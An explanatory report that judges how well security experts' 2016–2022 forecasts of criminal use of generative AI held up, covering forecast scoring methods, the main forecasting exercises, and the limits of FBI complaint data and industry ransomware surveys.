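# How well security experts predicted the criminal use of generative AI

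## How a forecast about crime can be scored

Between 2016 and 2022, security and AI researchers, police bodies and security companies published forecasts of how criminals would use artificial intelligence (AI). They expected criminals to use it to write fraudulent messages, imitate voices and faces, and break into computers. These are among the few expert forecasts of harm from AI that are old enough to check, so their accuracy is of interest beyond crime.

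Most predictions about AI are not scored. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that nobody can grade forecasts of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) because it has not arrived, and that earlier predictions about AI mostly had "fuzzy targets and no systematic tracking". In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament designed to be scored, putting 172 questions to 169 subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate prediction), but it has so far shown little about how well they predict harm. Its review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, covers the 38 questions with known answers, and those on AI concern test scores and other signs of technical progress rather than damage to victims.

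### The crimes and the tools

Generative AI systems produce text, code, images, audio or video on request. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are generative AI systems trained to produce text and code. Most of the forecasts were made before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the forecasters had to guess both what the technology would be able to do and what criminals would want to do with it.

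Phishing means sending messages that trick people into giving up money, passwords or access. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one target. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that it works better but takes more labor, because the attacker has to pick a worthwhile victim, study that person's contacts and write something plausible. A deepfake is AI-made audio, image or video that imitates a real person. Malware is software written to damage, spy on or take over computers, and ransomware is malware used for extortion, usually by locking a victim's files or threatening to publish them. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results.

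Researchers often show that an attack is possible before any criminal attempts it. Such a demonstration, called a proof of concept, provides evidence about the technology but little evidence about crime.

Few cybercriminals make everything they use. They rent or buy tools, access and labour from one another in a market known as cybercrime-as-a-service. Europol's *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2026* describes specialised online markets for bank accounts, card data, malware, login details for other people's networks and tools for getting round one-time passwords. Ransomware developers run their products as platforms and compete for "affiliates", who carry out the attacks; Europol observed more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025. Its *Organised Crime Online* (2025) also includes forums selling stolen data in this economy. The market matters for any forecast about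 the skill barrier, which is the knowledge a person needs to commit a given cybercrime. People who could not write malware could already rent it, so for many crimes the barrier AI had to lower was already fairly low.

### Calibration and the Brier score

If a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance and it happens, that one event cannot show whether the forecaster was wrong, because things with a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten. With enough forecasts, an observer can test the forecaster's calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the forecast events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 30% of the events given a 30% chance happen, and about 80% of those given an 80% chance.

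In the tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. This result alone is weak evidence about the superforecasters' calibration, because events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries. The evidence is stronger when combined with three other questions about AI test scores, on which the superforecasters also underestimated AI.

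The usual way to put a number on accuracy is the Brier score, named after a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. For events that either happen or do not, the formula is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where N is the number of events, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is a perfect score. A forecaster who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

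Here are two invented forecasters and five invented events, all due within one year.

| Event | Happened? | Ana's forecast | Ana's squared error | Ben's forecast | Ben's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank loses money to a cloned voice | Yes (1) | 0.8 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| Police charge someone over AI-written phishing | Yes (1) | 0.7 | 0.09 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| AI-written ransomware closes a hospital | No (0) | 0.6 | 0.36 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
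| A deepfake video call costs a firm $50 million | No (0) | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Criminals crash a driverless car on purpose | No (0) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| **Brier score (average)** | | | **0.108** | | **0.200** |

Ana and Ben both favored the correct outcome for four of the five events and the wrong one for the hospital ransomware attack. Ana scores better because she was unsure about the attack, while Ben was certain it would happen. If it had happened, Ben would have scored a perfect 0 and Ana 0.068. Five events are too few to tell whether a better score reflects skill or luck.

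Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. He wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". He also supplied a benchmark. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the forecaster scored 0.19, which is better than the 0.42 for stating a 30% chance of rain every time. (Brier added the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2; on the scale used above, the figures are 0.095 and 0.21.) The difference shows how much the forecaster knew beyond the ordinary frequency of rain. A crime that nobody has yet committed with AI has no past frequency to use as a benchmark.

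Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Someone who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the chance of rain every day will be well calibrated, but won't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The Brier score reflects both whether the probabilities match the frequencies and whether the forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones.

### Why most of the old forecasts have no score

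To be scored, a forecast must give a probability, an event that observers can recognise and a date. Most forecasts of AI crime from before 2023 lack at least one of these, and many lack all three. Brundage and colleagues wrote that AI "may" lower the cost of attacks and that attackers "could" gain new methods. Elsewhere they wrote "we expect", which is firmer but still not a probability. They described their scenarios as "not intended to be definitive forecasts". That was candid and sensible in a document meant to prompt precautions, but a statement that something may happen cannot be scored, because it is consistent with either outcome.

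Readers cannot reliably infer a probability from a forecast expressed in words. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes a poll by the forecasting company Good Judgment in which workshop participants took "fair chance" to mean anything from 15% to 75%. Vague wording also loses information. Zeckhauser (2017) and co-authors rounded 888,328 numerical geopolitical forecasts into the coarse bands that common verbal expressions imply, and the rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. A security expert who writes "likely" instead of "70%" may therefore leave out some real knowledge along with the false precision.

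Imprecise forecasts can be partly scored by asking readers what probabilities they convey. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, extracted 237 predicted events from 14 published documents on international politics. They asked readers to write down the probability that each document gave to its predicted events, leaving their own opinions aside. Other people, who had not seen the forecasts, then judged whether each event had occurred. For the 187 events the team could resolve, the average gap between forecast and outcome was 0.356, not far below the 0.5 that anyone can get by answering 50% every time. Calibration looked better, with the inferred probabilities differing from the observed frequencies by 0.11 on average.

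The method would be difficult to apply to AI crime for two reasons. When two of Lehner's judges both gave a definite verdict on whether an event had happened, they agreed only 79% of the time, and those were public political events, which are easier to observe than fraud. The method also excludes conditional forecasts, such as the central predictions of Brundage and colleagues, which describe the attacks to expect "if adequate defenses are not developed".

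Leaving the old forecasts unexamined also risks letting experts misremember what they predicted. Lehner and colleagues suspect that forecasters remember a phrase like "fair chance" as having meant a high probability when the event occurred and a low one when it did not, and security experts are probably prone to the same error.

### Five kinds of claim

A forecast that gives no probability can still be right or wrong. Forecasts of AI crime contain five kinds of claims, and one sentence can combine several. For example, "Within three years, beginners using AI will double losses from phishing" is a claim about direction, timing, size and who benefits. It could be right that losses would grow but wrong that beginners would cause the growth.

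| Claim | What counts as a hit | What counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Direction: will this use of AI grow? | Criminals use AI for the attack more than before | Use stays flat or falls |
| Ranking: which attacks matter most? | Attacks near the top of the list do more harm than those near the bottom | A low-ranked or unlisted attack does more harm than one near the top |
| Timing: when? | Criminals use the method within the stated period | The period ends without such use, or the use arrives long before the forecaster expected it |
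| Size: how much? | The measured figure is close to the forecast | The figure is far above or below it |
| Who benefits? | The group the forecaster named gains most | Another group gains most |

The direction of change is the easiest part of a forecast to get right. If a new tool becomes cheaper every year, more criminals will probably use it, as will other people. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. A crime forecaster who does no better than such a rule has shown little insight. It is also easy to credit AI with growth it did not cause, since phishing can increase even in a year when AI adds nothing to it.

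Ranking threats is harder for forecasters because they cannot hedge by calling every threat serious. Scoring a ranking requires a common measure of harm, and the choice of measure can decide the result. For example, a deepfake call that costs a company $20 million does more financial harm than a scam that takes $10 each from a million people, but the scam ranks higher if harm is measured by the number of victims.

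Scoring the timing of a forecast requires choosing which event to date. A proof of concept, the first criminal case and routine criminal use may be years apart, and a sympathetic reader can pick whichever is closest to the predicted date. A proof of concept should not count towards a forecast of crime. The first criminal case is enough if the forecast was that "criminals will try this", but not if it was that "this will become a common threat".

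A bank or police force setting a budget most needs forecasts of how large a crime problem will be, but these forecasts are also the most affected by bad measurement. If estimates of current losses differ by a factor of three, it isn't clear that a forecast off by a factor of two was wrong.

Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make more people able to carry out attacks, and to let those who already could attack more often. Either change would increase the number of attacks, so a rising count is not enough to tell which one happened. Scoring the prediction about newcomers as correct requires evidence about the attackers, such as what they could do before they had the tool.

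### Warnings that prevent harm, and forecasts without an end date

A forecast of crime, unlike a forecast of rain, may change what happens, because potential victims read it. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote about such cases in 1936, and Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, calls a belief a "suicidal prophecy" if it leads people to act in a way that makes it untrue. Suppose a bank reads that criminals will clone its executives' voices, and starts to confirm every large transfer by calling back on a known number. The fraud then fails, and anyone who looks only at losses will conclude that the warning was mistaken.

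If a bank heeds a warning about cloned voices and introduces call-back checks, the fraud may not happen and the warning may look wrong. To show that the warning was right, one would need to know what would have happened had the bank ignored it. Biggs discusses the same difficulty for self-fulfilling prophecies, which researchers can sometimes get round with experiments or with natural experiments, where real life supplies the comparison. For AI crime, the nearest equivalent is to compare firms that adopted a defence with similar firms that did not. Failed attempts are also evidence. If criminals repeatedly tried the cloned voice and the call-back stopped them, the forecaster was right about the threat. If hardly anyone tried, the warning was probably wrong, though a defence that criminals know about can also deter them.

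Any forecaster whose predicted attack did not happen can claim that the warning prevented it. That claim deserves credit only where someone can point to a defence that people adopted after the warning and that plausibly blocked the attack. Brundage and colleagues made a conditional forecast, about what would happen without good defences. Where good defences did appear, that forecast remains untested and counts as neither a hit nor a miss.

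The other trap is an open horizon. A forecast that sets no deadline can never be proved wrong. If an expert wrote in 2018 that malware would one day choose its own targets, and no criminal had used such malware by 2026, the fair verdict would be "not yet", because the expert could still be right in 2040. Such a forecast also earns less credit if it comes true, since its author took no risk of being wrong.

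A forecast that states a number of years may still not say when a crime will appear. Brundage and colleagues limited themselves to technologies that already existed, at least as research demonstrations, or were plausible within five years. That period began in February 2018 and ended in February 2023, about three months after the release of ChatGPT. But the limit applied to the technology, and they set no date by which criminals would use it. If a crime first appeared in 2025 using methods from 2022, it is hard to say whether they got the timing right.

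If a forecast gives no date and the predicted event hasn't happened, how much that counts against the forecast depends on the period the forecaster had in mind. If the expert of 2018 thought the malware had an even chance of appearing within five years, its absence after eight is some evidence of a mistake. If the expert was thinking of the next thirty years, its absence so far is very little evidence.

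## The forecasts made before 2023 and how they were produced

Early forecasters of AI crime used different methods. One security company polled people at a conference. Some researchers reasoned from what AI could do, others sorted imagined crimes by severity, and a few started from what criminals were already doing. Each method tended to produce a different kind of claim, and only the conference poll produced a forecast with a firm deadline.

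### Asking people at a conference

In late July 2017 Cylance, an American security company, surveyed 100 people at Black Hat USA, an annual conference for security professionals. Cylance reported in *Black Hat Attendees See AI as Double-Edged Sword* (2017) that 62% of them saw "a high possibility that AI could be used by hackers for offensive purposes". It placed this result under a heading about the next 12 months, so the forecast period ended in the summer of 2018.

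Later accounts stated the result more firmly than the respondents had. Cylance itself wrote "will be used" in its subtitle, although the finding was only "could be used". Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosec Pros* opened with the firmer wording but kept the phrase "high possibility" further down. TelecomTV's *"Weaponised AI" will be used to carry out cyber attacks* reported that the experts expected AI to become "a primary means" of attack. Six months later, Brundage and colleagues repeated "will be used" as evidence of expert opinion. These later versions are not a sound basis for scoring the respondents, who did not make the firmer claim.

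Cylance's 62% is the share of respondents who thought the chance was high, not a 62% probability. It doesn't show how high each respondent thought the chance was. Suppose 62 out of 100 people put the chance at 60% and the other 38 put it at 10%. Their average is 41%. If the 62 put it at 95% and the 38 at 50%, the average is 78%, yet the reported figure could be 62% in both cases. If everyone put the chance at 65%, the reported figure might even be 100%. Calculating a Brier score would require the individual probabilities, which Cylance didn't publish.

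The forecast would be hard to score even if respondents had given probabilities, because "used by hackers" could mean one experiment by one person or a change in how most attacks work. In February 2018, halfway through the 12 months, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. They added that investigators may be unable to tell whether a successful attack used AI, human labour or simple automation, so the respondents could have been right without anyone knowing.

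### Reasoning from the properties of AI

Brundage and colleagues began with a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, two centres that studied threats to humanity as a whole, invited specialists in AI, cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. After background talks that focused on neglected risks, small groups discussed possible attacks and then possible defences. On the second day a smaller group voted on which defences looked useful and practical. They did not vote on the attacks, so the workshop produced no probabilities or ranking for them.

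Brundage, Avin and others then wrote a draft from the workshop notes and further research, and sent it to everyone who had attended and to other experts. The final version, published a year after the workshop, has 26 authors. They acknowledged "many disagreements" among themselves but didn't say which forecasts they disagreed about, so readers can't tell whether all 26 firmly held a prediction or most of them just found it acceptable.

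Their forecasts rest on an argument rather than on data about crime. It starts from several properties of AI:

- AI is *efficient*: once trained, a system can do a task faster or more cheaply than a person.
- AI is *scalable*: with more computing power or more copies, a system can do the task many more times.
- AI spreads quickly, because other people can often reproduce a new method within days or weeks.
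- AI can exceed human ability at some tasks.
- AI can make attackers more anonymous and put more psychological distance between them and their victims.
- AI systems have weaknesses of their own, such as misreading an image after someone has changed a few pixels.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted three effects from these properties, assuming defences do not keep up. The first is that existing threats expand. Efficiency and quick spread bring in new attackers, and scalability lets existing ones attack more often. Both changes make it worthwhile to attack people who previously weren't worth the effort. Anonymity and distance may also make some people more willing to attack.

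A hypothetical example shows how AI could widen the range of targets for spear phishing. Suppose a criminal spends $50 in labour researching one person and writing a convincing message, and one message in 50 succeeds. Each success then costs $2,500, so only victims who will lose more than that are worth pursuing. If AI cuts the cost of a message to 50 cents and the success rate stays the same, each success costs $25, and almost anyone becomes a worthwhile target.

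AI also creates new threats. Some arise because AI can do things people cannot, such as imitate a stranger's voice exactly or steer malware inside a computer with no outside connection. Others arise because attackers can exploit weaknesses in the AI systems their victims use.

Finally, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that the typical character of attacks would change. Criminals have usually had to choose between sending many crude attacks and sending a few good ones. AI makes that trade-off less severe, so the paper predicted more effective and more finely targeted attacks. It also predicted that attacks would become harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems.

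This argument is weakest on whether criminals would want to use AI. Brundage and colleagues listed reasons for them to try it, including speed, labour costs and the difficulty of hiring skilled people, but did not compare AI in any detail with the tools criminals already had. They also observed that generic phishing is profitable despite very low success rates, which is a reason some criminals might not bother to improve it. Still, they expected malicious use of AI to grow along with ordinary use, as it had with electricity and computer networks, because at some point it becomes easier to use such a technology than to avoid it. This is a sound reason to expect malicious use to grow, but it does not establish when that would happen.

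The authors illustrated the argument with 19 scenarios, eight of them in what they called digital security:

- automated social engineering (manipulating people into unsafe actions), using messages built from victims' online information
- faster discovery of software flaws, and of code to exploit them
- hacking tools that choose targets, avoid detection and respond to what the target does
- floods of traffic that look human and overwhelm an online service
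- automation of criminals' routine tasks, such as processing payments or talking to ransomware victims
- selection of victims by estimated wealth and willingness to pay
- corruption of the data from which other people's AI systems learn
- copying of a company's private AI model by sending it inputs and studying its outputs

The other eleven scenarios concern physical attacks, such as those with drones, and political ones, such as automated propaganda. The authors warned that some scenarios might not be technically possible within five years, that others might be possible but not happen, and that criminals would invent uses nobody had foreseen. They also wrote short stories based on the scenarios. In one, a gang's AI-assisted ransomware infects hundreds of millions of devices and demands €300 from each victim. The stories contain the kind of detail needed to score a forecast, but the authors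 presented them as hypothetical.

Their caution was uneven. They thought it likely that attacks using machine learning (AI that learns patterns from data) would appear "soon, if they have not done so already", and in their conclusion they raised the possibility of "an epidemic of intelligent computer viruses". These phrases leave readers with a stronger forecast than the caveats do.

### Sorting crimes by severity

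To decide which threats to prepare for, a police force needs them ranked. In February 2019 the Dawes Centre for Future Crime at University College London (UCL) held a two-day workshop to produce such a ranking, and the organisers published the results in August 2020. The 31 delegates were 14 academics, ten people from the public sector (including police, defence and the UK's National Crime Agency) and seven from private companies. They looked up to 15 years ahead, to 2034.

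The organisers first collected examples of AI crime from research, news reports and even fiction. Delegates then worked in six mixed groups, rating these crimes and any others they thought of. They rated each crime on four dimensions:

- *harm* to victims or society
- *criminal profit*, meaning success in whatever the criminal wanted, including terror
- *achievability*, or how feasible the crime would be
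- *defeatability*, which here means how difficult the crime would be to defeat

Despite the name, a high defeatability score meant that defenders would struggle to stop the crime, because a higher score on any dimension was worse for the public.

For each dimension, a group placed crimes written on sticky notes on a grid of 16 squares. The grid had seven columns, with one square at each end and four in the middle, so delegates had to reserve the extremes for a few crimes. This technique, a simplified form of "Q-sorting", saves people from arguing over the exact order of items in the middle. The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, merged crimes that were nearly the same and averaged the groups' scores. They then rescaled each dimension so that the average crime scored 0 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, was 1. They combined the four results as follows:

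severity = min[achievability + defeatability, harm + profit]

The first sum stands for the chance that criminals could carry out the crime successfully, and the second for how bad the result would be. The ranking uses the smaller of the two ("min"), so a crime ranks high only if both sums are high.

In an invented example, fraudsters clone a head teacher's voice to ask parents for money. The crime scores 0.8 for achievability, 0.9 for defeatability, 0.6 for harm and 0.5 for profit. Achievability and defeatability add up to 1.7, and harm and profit add up to 1.1. The crime's severity is the smaller sum, 1.1. A reader who took defeatability to mean ease of defeat would subtract the 0.9 instead of adding it. The first sum would then be −0.1, and a serious threat would look slightly less severe than average.

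The formula mishandles likelihood. A crime that is almost impossible to commit (−2) and almost impossible to stop (+2) gets a first sum of 0, the same as a crime that is average in both respects. But a crime that nobody can commit is no threat, however hard it would be to stop. The organisers knew their weighting was rough. They called the result only broadly indicative and sorted the final 18 crimes into eight levels to avoid false precision.

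A more basic limit is that all the scores are relative. The grid and the rescaling spread the crimes around an average of zero, whether the crimes are all serious or all trivial. The workshop therefore forecast which AI crimes would be worse than others, but not how much damage any of them would do. It also didn't predict the order in which they would appear. A crime near the top could appear in 2033 and still fall within the forecast's horizon, so any judgment made in 2026, about halfway through, is provisional.

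Recent events probably influenced the ranking. The organisers thought that anxiety about disinformation and election interference had shaped the discussions. During the workshop, newspapers reported that an AI developer thought its new text generator might be too dangerous to release, and the organisers wrote that this story underlined how achievable AI-written fake news was. Delegates ranked faked audio and video as the most worrying crime and placed fake news among the top six.

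### Starting from what criminals already did

In 2020 the security company Trend Micro, the United Nations crime institute UNICRI and the European Union's police agency Europol asked the more modest question of whether anyone had seen criminals use AI. Their report, *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, combines their own research with the results of a workshop held that March. Participants included members of the International Criminal Court and of Europol's cybercrime task force and advisory groups.

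The seven authors looked for evidence in places that the Oxford and UCL workshops had not searched. They checked malware collections for traces of common machine-learning software, and Trend Micro's records for malicious programs that connected to commercial AI services. They found neither, but noted that this could not prove that no such malware existed. On criminal forums, they found sellers asking about $54 a week for a program that used AI to solve CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to block bots. Others offered bots that imitated human listeners on Spotify to earn money from fake plays.

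Two years after the deadline in the Cylance survey, Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol still described AI-assisted malware as in its infancy and most of the attacks they covered as theoretical. Attackers may have used AI without being detected, but if the survey's respondents expected a visible change within a year, they were too early.

The paper separates present uses from future ones, which makes it easier to check than a list that mixes the two. But its "present" section oddly includes researchers' proofs of concept as well as criminal activity. At one point it calls the attack techniques that researchers had studied "proof that criminals are already taking steps" towards wider use of AI, but a security researcher's demonstration does not show that criminals are taking such steps.

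Their future scenarios range from automated fraud to the hijacking of delivery drones. They placed these in the "near future" or the "not-too-distant future" and named no year. They described the exercise as imagining "speculative scenarios that are likely to happen", a phrase that could fit almost any probability. They had an advantage over the earlier workshops because the AI company OpenAI had announced GPT-3, a large language model that could write fluent prose and working code, in June 2020. They thought GPT-3's impact might rival that of deepfakes, and that it could help people with little technical knowledge to commit cybercrime.

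Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol also asked why criminals had made less use of deepfakes than people had expected since 2017. They suggested, among other reasons, that older methods were cheaper, easier and probably more effective. The Oxford argument had largely lacked this comparison between AI and criminals' existing tools.

### Asking whether attackers needed AI

The same comparison is central to the most sceptical of these forecasts, *Automating Cyber Attacks* (Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues, 2020), which argued that most attackers had no obvious need for machine learning. Its five authors worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University.

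They divided a cyberattack into the steps that security specialists call the "kill chain", and at each step asked what ordinary automation already achieved before considering what machine learning might add. In this sequence, an attacker chooses and studies a target, prepares malicious code, delivers it, sets up a channel for controlling it, moves through the victim's network and finally achieves their aim, such as stealing files.

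Attackers could already automate much of their work without machine learning. They have had free programs for scanning other people's networks since the late 1990s. Metasploit, a widely used testing tool, offers thousands of ready-made exploits for known software flaws and can try them automatically. Another tool combines Metasploit with a search engine for vulnerable machines on the internet. Machine learning needed relevant data and was complicated to set up, so an attacker whose existing tools worked would adopt it only for a benefit those tools could not provide.

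Buchanan and colleagues expected machine learning to increase both the scale and the success rate of spear phishing in the near term, because that work was still largely manual. They agreed with the Oxford authors and the UCL delegates on this point. Over the "medium-to-long term" they saw the most promise in reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, though they called its impact speculative. Ben Buchanan similarly testified to a committee of the US Congress that AI would change cyberattacks but would not replace the human element, according to CSET's *Artificial Intelligence and Cyber Threats*.

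They also wrote that attackers' lack of interest might end if existing automation became less effective or machine learning became more accessible. Two years later, ChatGPT largely met the second condition by giving anyone with a web browser a trained model that needed no data or set-up. Growth in criminal use after 2022 therefore does not refute the forecast, which would be wrong only if attackers had widely adopted machine learning while it was still difficult to use. The forecast was more useful than a bare "may" because it identified what to watch, but they did not say when either condition would be met.

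### Who was asked and what they stood to gain

The forecasts differ too much in form for anyone to score them on one scale.

| Forecast | Who took part | Horizon | What it claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylance | 100 conference attendees | 12 months | Share of people who saw a high possibility of AI attacks |
| Brundage and colleagues | 36 workshop participants; 26 authors | Technology plausible within five years | How threats would change without adequate defences |
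| UCL workshop | 31 delegates | Up to 15 years | Which AI crimes would be worse than others |
| Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol | Police and industry workshop; seven authors | "Near future" | What criminals were doing, and what they might do |
| Buchanan and colleagues | Five authors | Near term, and medium to long term | Which steps of an attack machine learning would help |

The forecasters also had different expertise. The Oxford participants were strong on AI and included researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft. None came from a police force or a bank, and only two of the 26 authors worked for a company that sold computer security. These authors were better placed to judge what AI would be able to do than what a fraudster would find worth the trouble. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol were stronger on crime than on AI, since their staff's job was to watch criminals. The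 UCL workshop came closest to combining both kinds of knowledge.

Cylance had the clearest commercial interest. It sold AI-based protection, as Infosecurity Magazine pointed out, and concluded from its own survey that AI attacks would make "smarter solutions" more necessary. Trend Micro also sells security products. Its partners had no product to sell, but police agencies and crime institutes can expect more support when people take cybercrime seriously. The three organisations jointly recommended more research, training and cooperation with industry.

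Brundage and colleagues had less obvious interests. Many of them studied the dangers of AI professionally, and they called for more research and funding in that field. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with such dangers, paid for part of the work. Three of the authors worked at OpenAI. The group proposed studying an arrangement in which developers keep powerful models on their own computers and let customers use them as a service. This can limit misuse, but it also suits a company with a model to sell. The paper itself warned against using fears of misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive was commercial.

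Forecasters mostly had more reason to overstate the threat than to understate it. Overstating it carried little risk, because few people go back to check, while a forecaster who understated it could face blame after the next large attack. These incentives do not show that any forecast was wrong, and companies that sell defences often have the best view of attacks. CSET's researchers had more to gain from scepticism, since arguing against the prevailing hype attracts attention in Washington. Even so, they described machine learning as "overhyped and yet still important" and urged the United States to explore it for its own cyber operations.

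The forecasts were also less independent of one another than their number suggests. At Black Hat in July 2017, where Cylance also conducted its poll, the researcher Hyrum Anderson presented an AI program that learned to alter malware until antivirus software missed it. Anderson later co-wrote the Oxford report with 25 others, and the report used this line of work as evidence. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol cited his talk in 2020. The UCL organisers knew the Oxford report and recommended it as an overview. Agreement between these groups is therefore weaker evidence than if each had reached its view separately.

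## How criminal use of AI is counted

Testing the forecasts requires data on what criminals have done with AI, and those data are poor. The criminologist Maras writes in *AI crime* that "we don't really know" how common such crime is. Countries have no shared definition of AI crime, no shared categories and no standard way of recording cases. Anyone checking a forecast has to rely on victims' complaints, surveys, company reports and news stories, all compiled for other purposes.

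### Why it is hard to tell whether a criminal used AI

Suppose a bank's customer receives a fluent email about a blocked card, follows the link and loses her savings. A large language model may have written the email, but so may a criminal who writes well, a hired translator, or someone who copied a real message from the bank. Brundage and colleagues recognised in 2018 that the text alone doesn't show which. Better models make the writer harder to identify, because their output contains fewer clues. Victims are most likely to notice the clumsy fakes, so any count that relies on victims will tend to miss the most skilful uses of AI.

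Criminals can also use AI in ways no victim will see, for example to shortlist targets, translate a ransom demand or correct errors in code. The best evidence of this usually comes from the attacker's side, such as conversations stored by an AI company, a seized laptop or a confession. Malware occasionally provides evidence if it contacts an AI service while running. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol looked for such malware in 2020 and found none. A crime is easier to attribute to AI when the AI output is itself illegal. Maras gives the example of Operation Cumberland, in which police from 19 countries pursued people linked to a platform for AI-generated sexual images of children.

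Even with proof that a criminal used AI, researchers must still decide what counts as an AI crime. One gang might use a chatbot to polish its ransom note, while another has an agent break into a network unaided. Only the second case would support a forecast of automated attacks. Maras also includes attacks on AI systems, such as corrupting their training data, and a criminal can carry out some of these without using AI.

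The use of AI in a crime also doesn't show that AI made a difference. The criminal who sent the bank email might have written an equally good one without help. Adding up the losses from every crime that involved AI therefore overstates the harm AI caused, unless all of those crimes would have failed without it.

### What the FBI's figures measure

The FBI runs the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where people and businesses can report online crime. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 AI-related complaints for 2025, with losses of $893 million. These made up 2.2% of the 1,008,597 complaints the center received and 4.3% of the $20.877 billion in total losses.

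A complaint counts as AI-related if it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)". The center's analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add such labels. The definition doesn't require anyone to examine the email or recording, so the label depends largely on what the victim noticed and reported.

This method can miss crimes that involved AI, since a victim who never suspected a cloned voice won't mention one. It can also count crimes that didn't involve AI. A victim who lost money to a fake fund that advertised "AI trading" may well mention AI, even if the fraudsters used none. Analysts may screen out some of these cases, because the FBI describes its labels in general as relating to the "medium or tool" of the crime, but the AI label's definition requires only a reference to AI.

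A simple formula shows how little the 2.2% reveals about the true share of crimes that involved AI:

r = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Here r is the share of complaints that mention AI, and p is the share in which criminals used it. A fraction s of AI crime victims mention AI, and a fraction f of all other victims mention it mistakenly. Nobody has measured s or f, so the table shows the p that would produce the FBI's 2.2% under invented values of each.

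| Victims of AI crime who mention AI (s) | Other victims who mention AI (f) | True share of AI crime (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 30% |
| 50% | 1% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.5% |

SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a news article on the figures, calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". The true losses are probably higher, since many victims never report them. AARP (2026), an American organisation for older people, also thinks that reported fraud losses are only a fraction of actual losses. It is less certain that the reported *share* of AI crime, 2.2%, is too low. In the last row of the table, the true share is lower than the reported one.

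Investment fraud cost victims $8.6 billion, of which complaints mentioning AI account for $632 million. The FBI reads too much into this gap when it takes it as "demonstrating that many victims do not realize" how far AI may be involved. Many victims probably don't realise, but the same gap would appear if fraudsters had used no AI in the remaining cases. Fraudsters can use human labour instead, and the FBI says that criminal groups based in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams, using trafficked people as forced labour.

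The FBI attributed $19 million in losses to romance and similar scams with a "likely AI-nexus", but SecureWorld overstated the FBI's certainty by calling it a "confirmed AI nexus".

The breakdown by type of crime is more informative than the total, but the ranking depends on whether it uses complaints or losses. Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses but 19% of the complaints. Extortion ranks second by number of AI-related complaints, with 1,764, but accounts for 0.3% of the losses.

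The average loss in AI-related complaints is about $39,900, nearly twice the $20,699 for all complaints. This doesn't mean that AI doubles a fraudster's takings, because investment fraud, which is far costlier than most other types, is more common among the AI-related complaints. Within investment fraud, the averages are much closer, at about $145,100 for complaints that mention AI and $118,500 overall.

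The figures are also less exact than they look. The crime types listed for AI-related complaints add up to 13,496, well short of 22,364. The number of complaints involving both AI and cryptocurrency is 7,623 in one table and 8,712 in another.

The most serious limit for scoring forecasts is that the FBI introduced the AI label only in 2025. Losses in phishing complaints rose from $18.7 million in 2023 to $215.8 million in 2025, but without AI labels for the earlier years, the FBI's data can't show whether AI contributed. Later editions will allow comparisons between years, but changes in how victims report crimes could distort them. If news coverage made every victim twice as likely to mention AI, both s and f would double, and the count would double even if criminals' behavior hadn't changed.

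### The claim that AI is linked to 84% of ransomware attacks

Of the 3,611 ransomware complaints the FBI received in 2025, 16 (0.4%) mention AI. In October 2026, CBS News reported a much higher figure in *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026). The figure came from the *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026), an annual survey by the American security company Semperis.

It isn't clear whether the 84% is a share of attacks or of victims. Semperis presents it as the share of attacks that "weaponized AI in some way". The CBS headline does the same, but the article beneath it refers to 84% of surveyed victims. The two shares can differ widely, because 69% of respondents said that ransomware attackers had targeted them more than once in the past year. If every company in a survey suffered five attacks, one of which involved AI, then AI would have affected 100% of victims but only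 20% of attacks.

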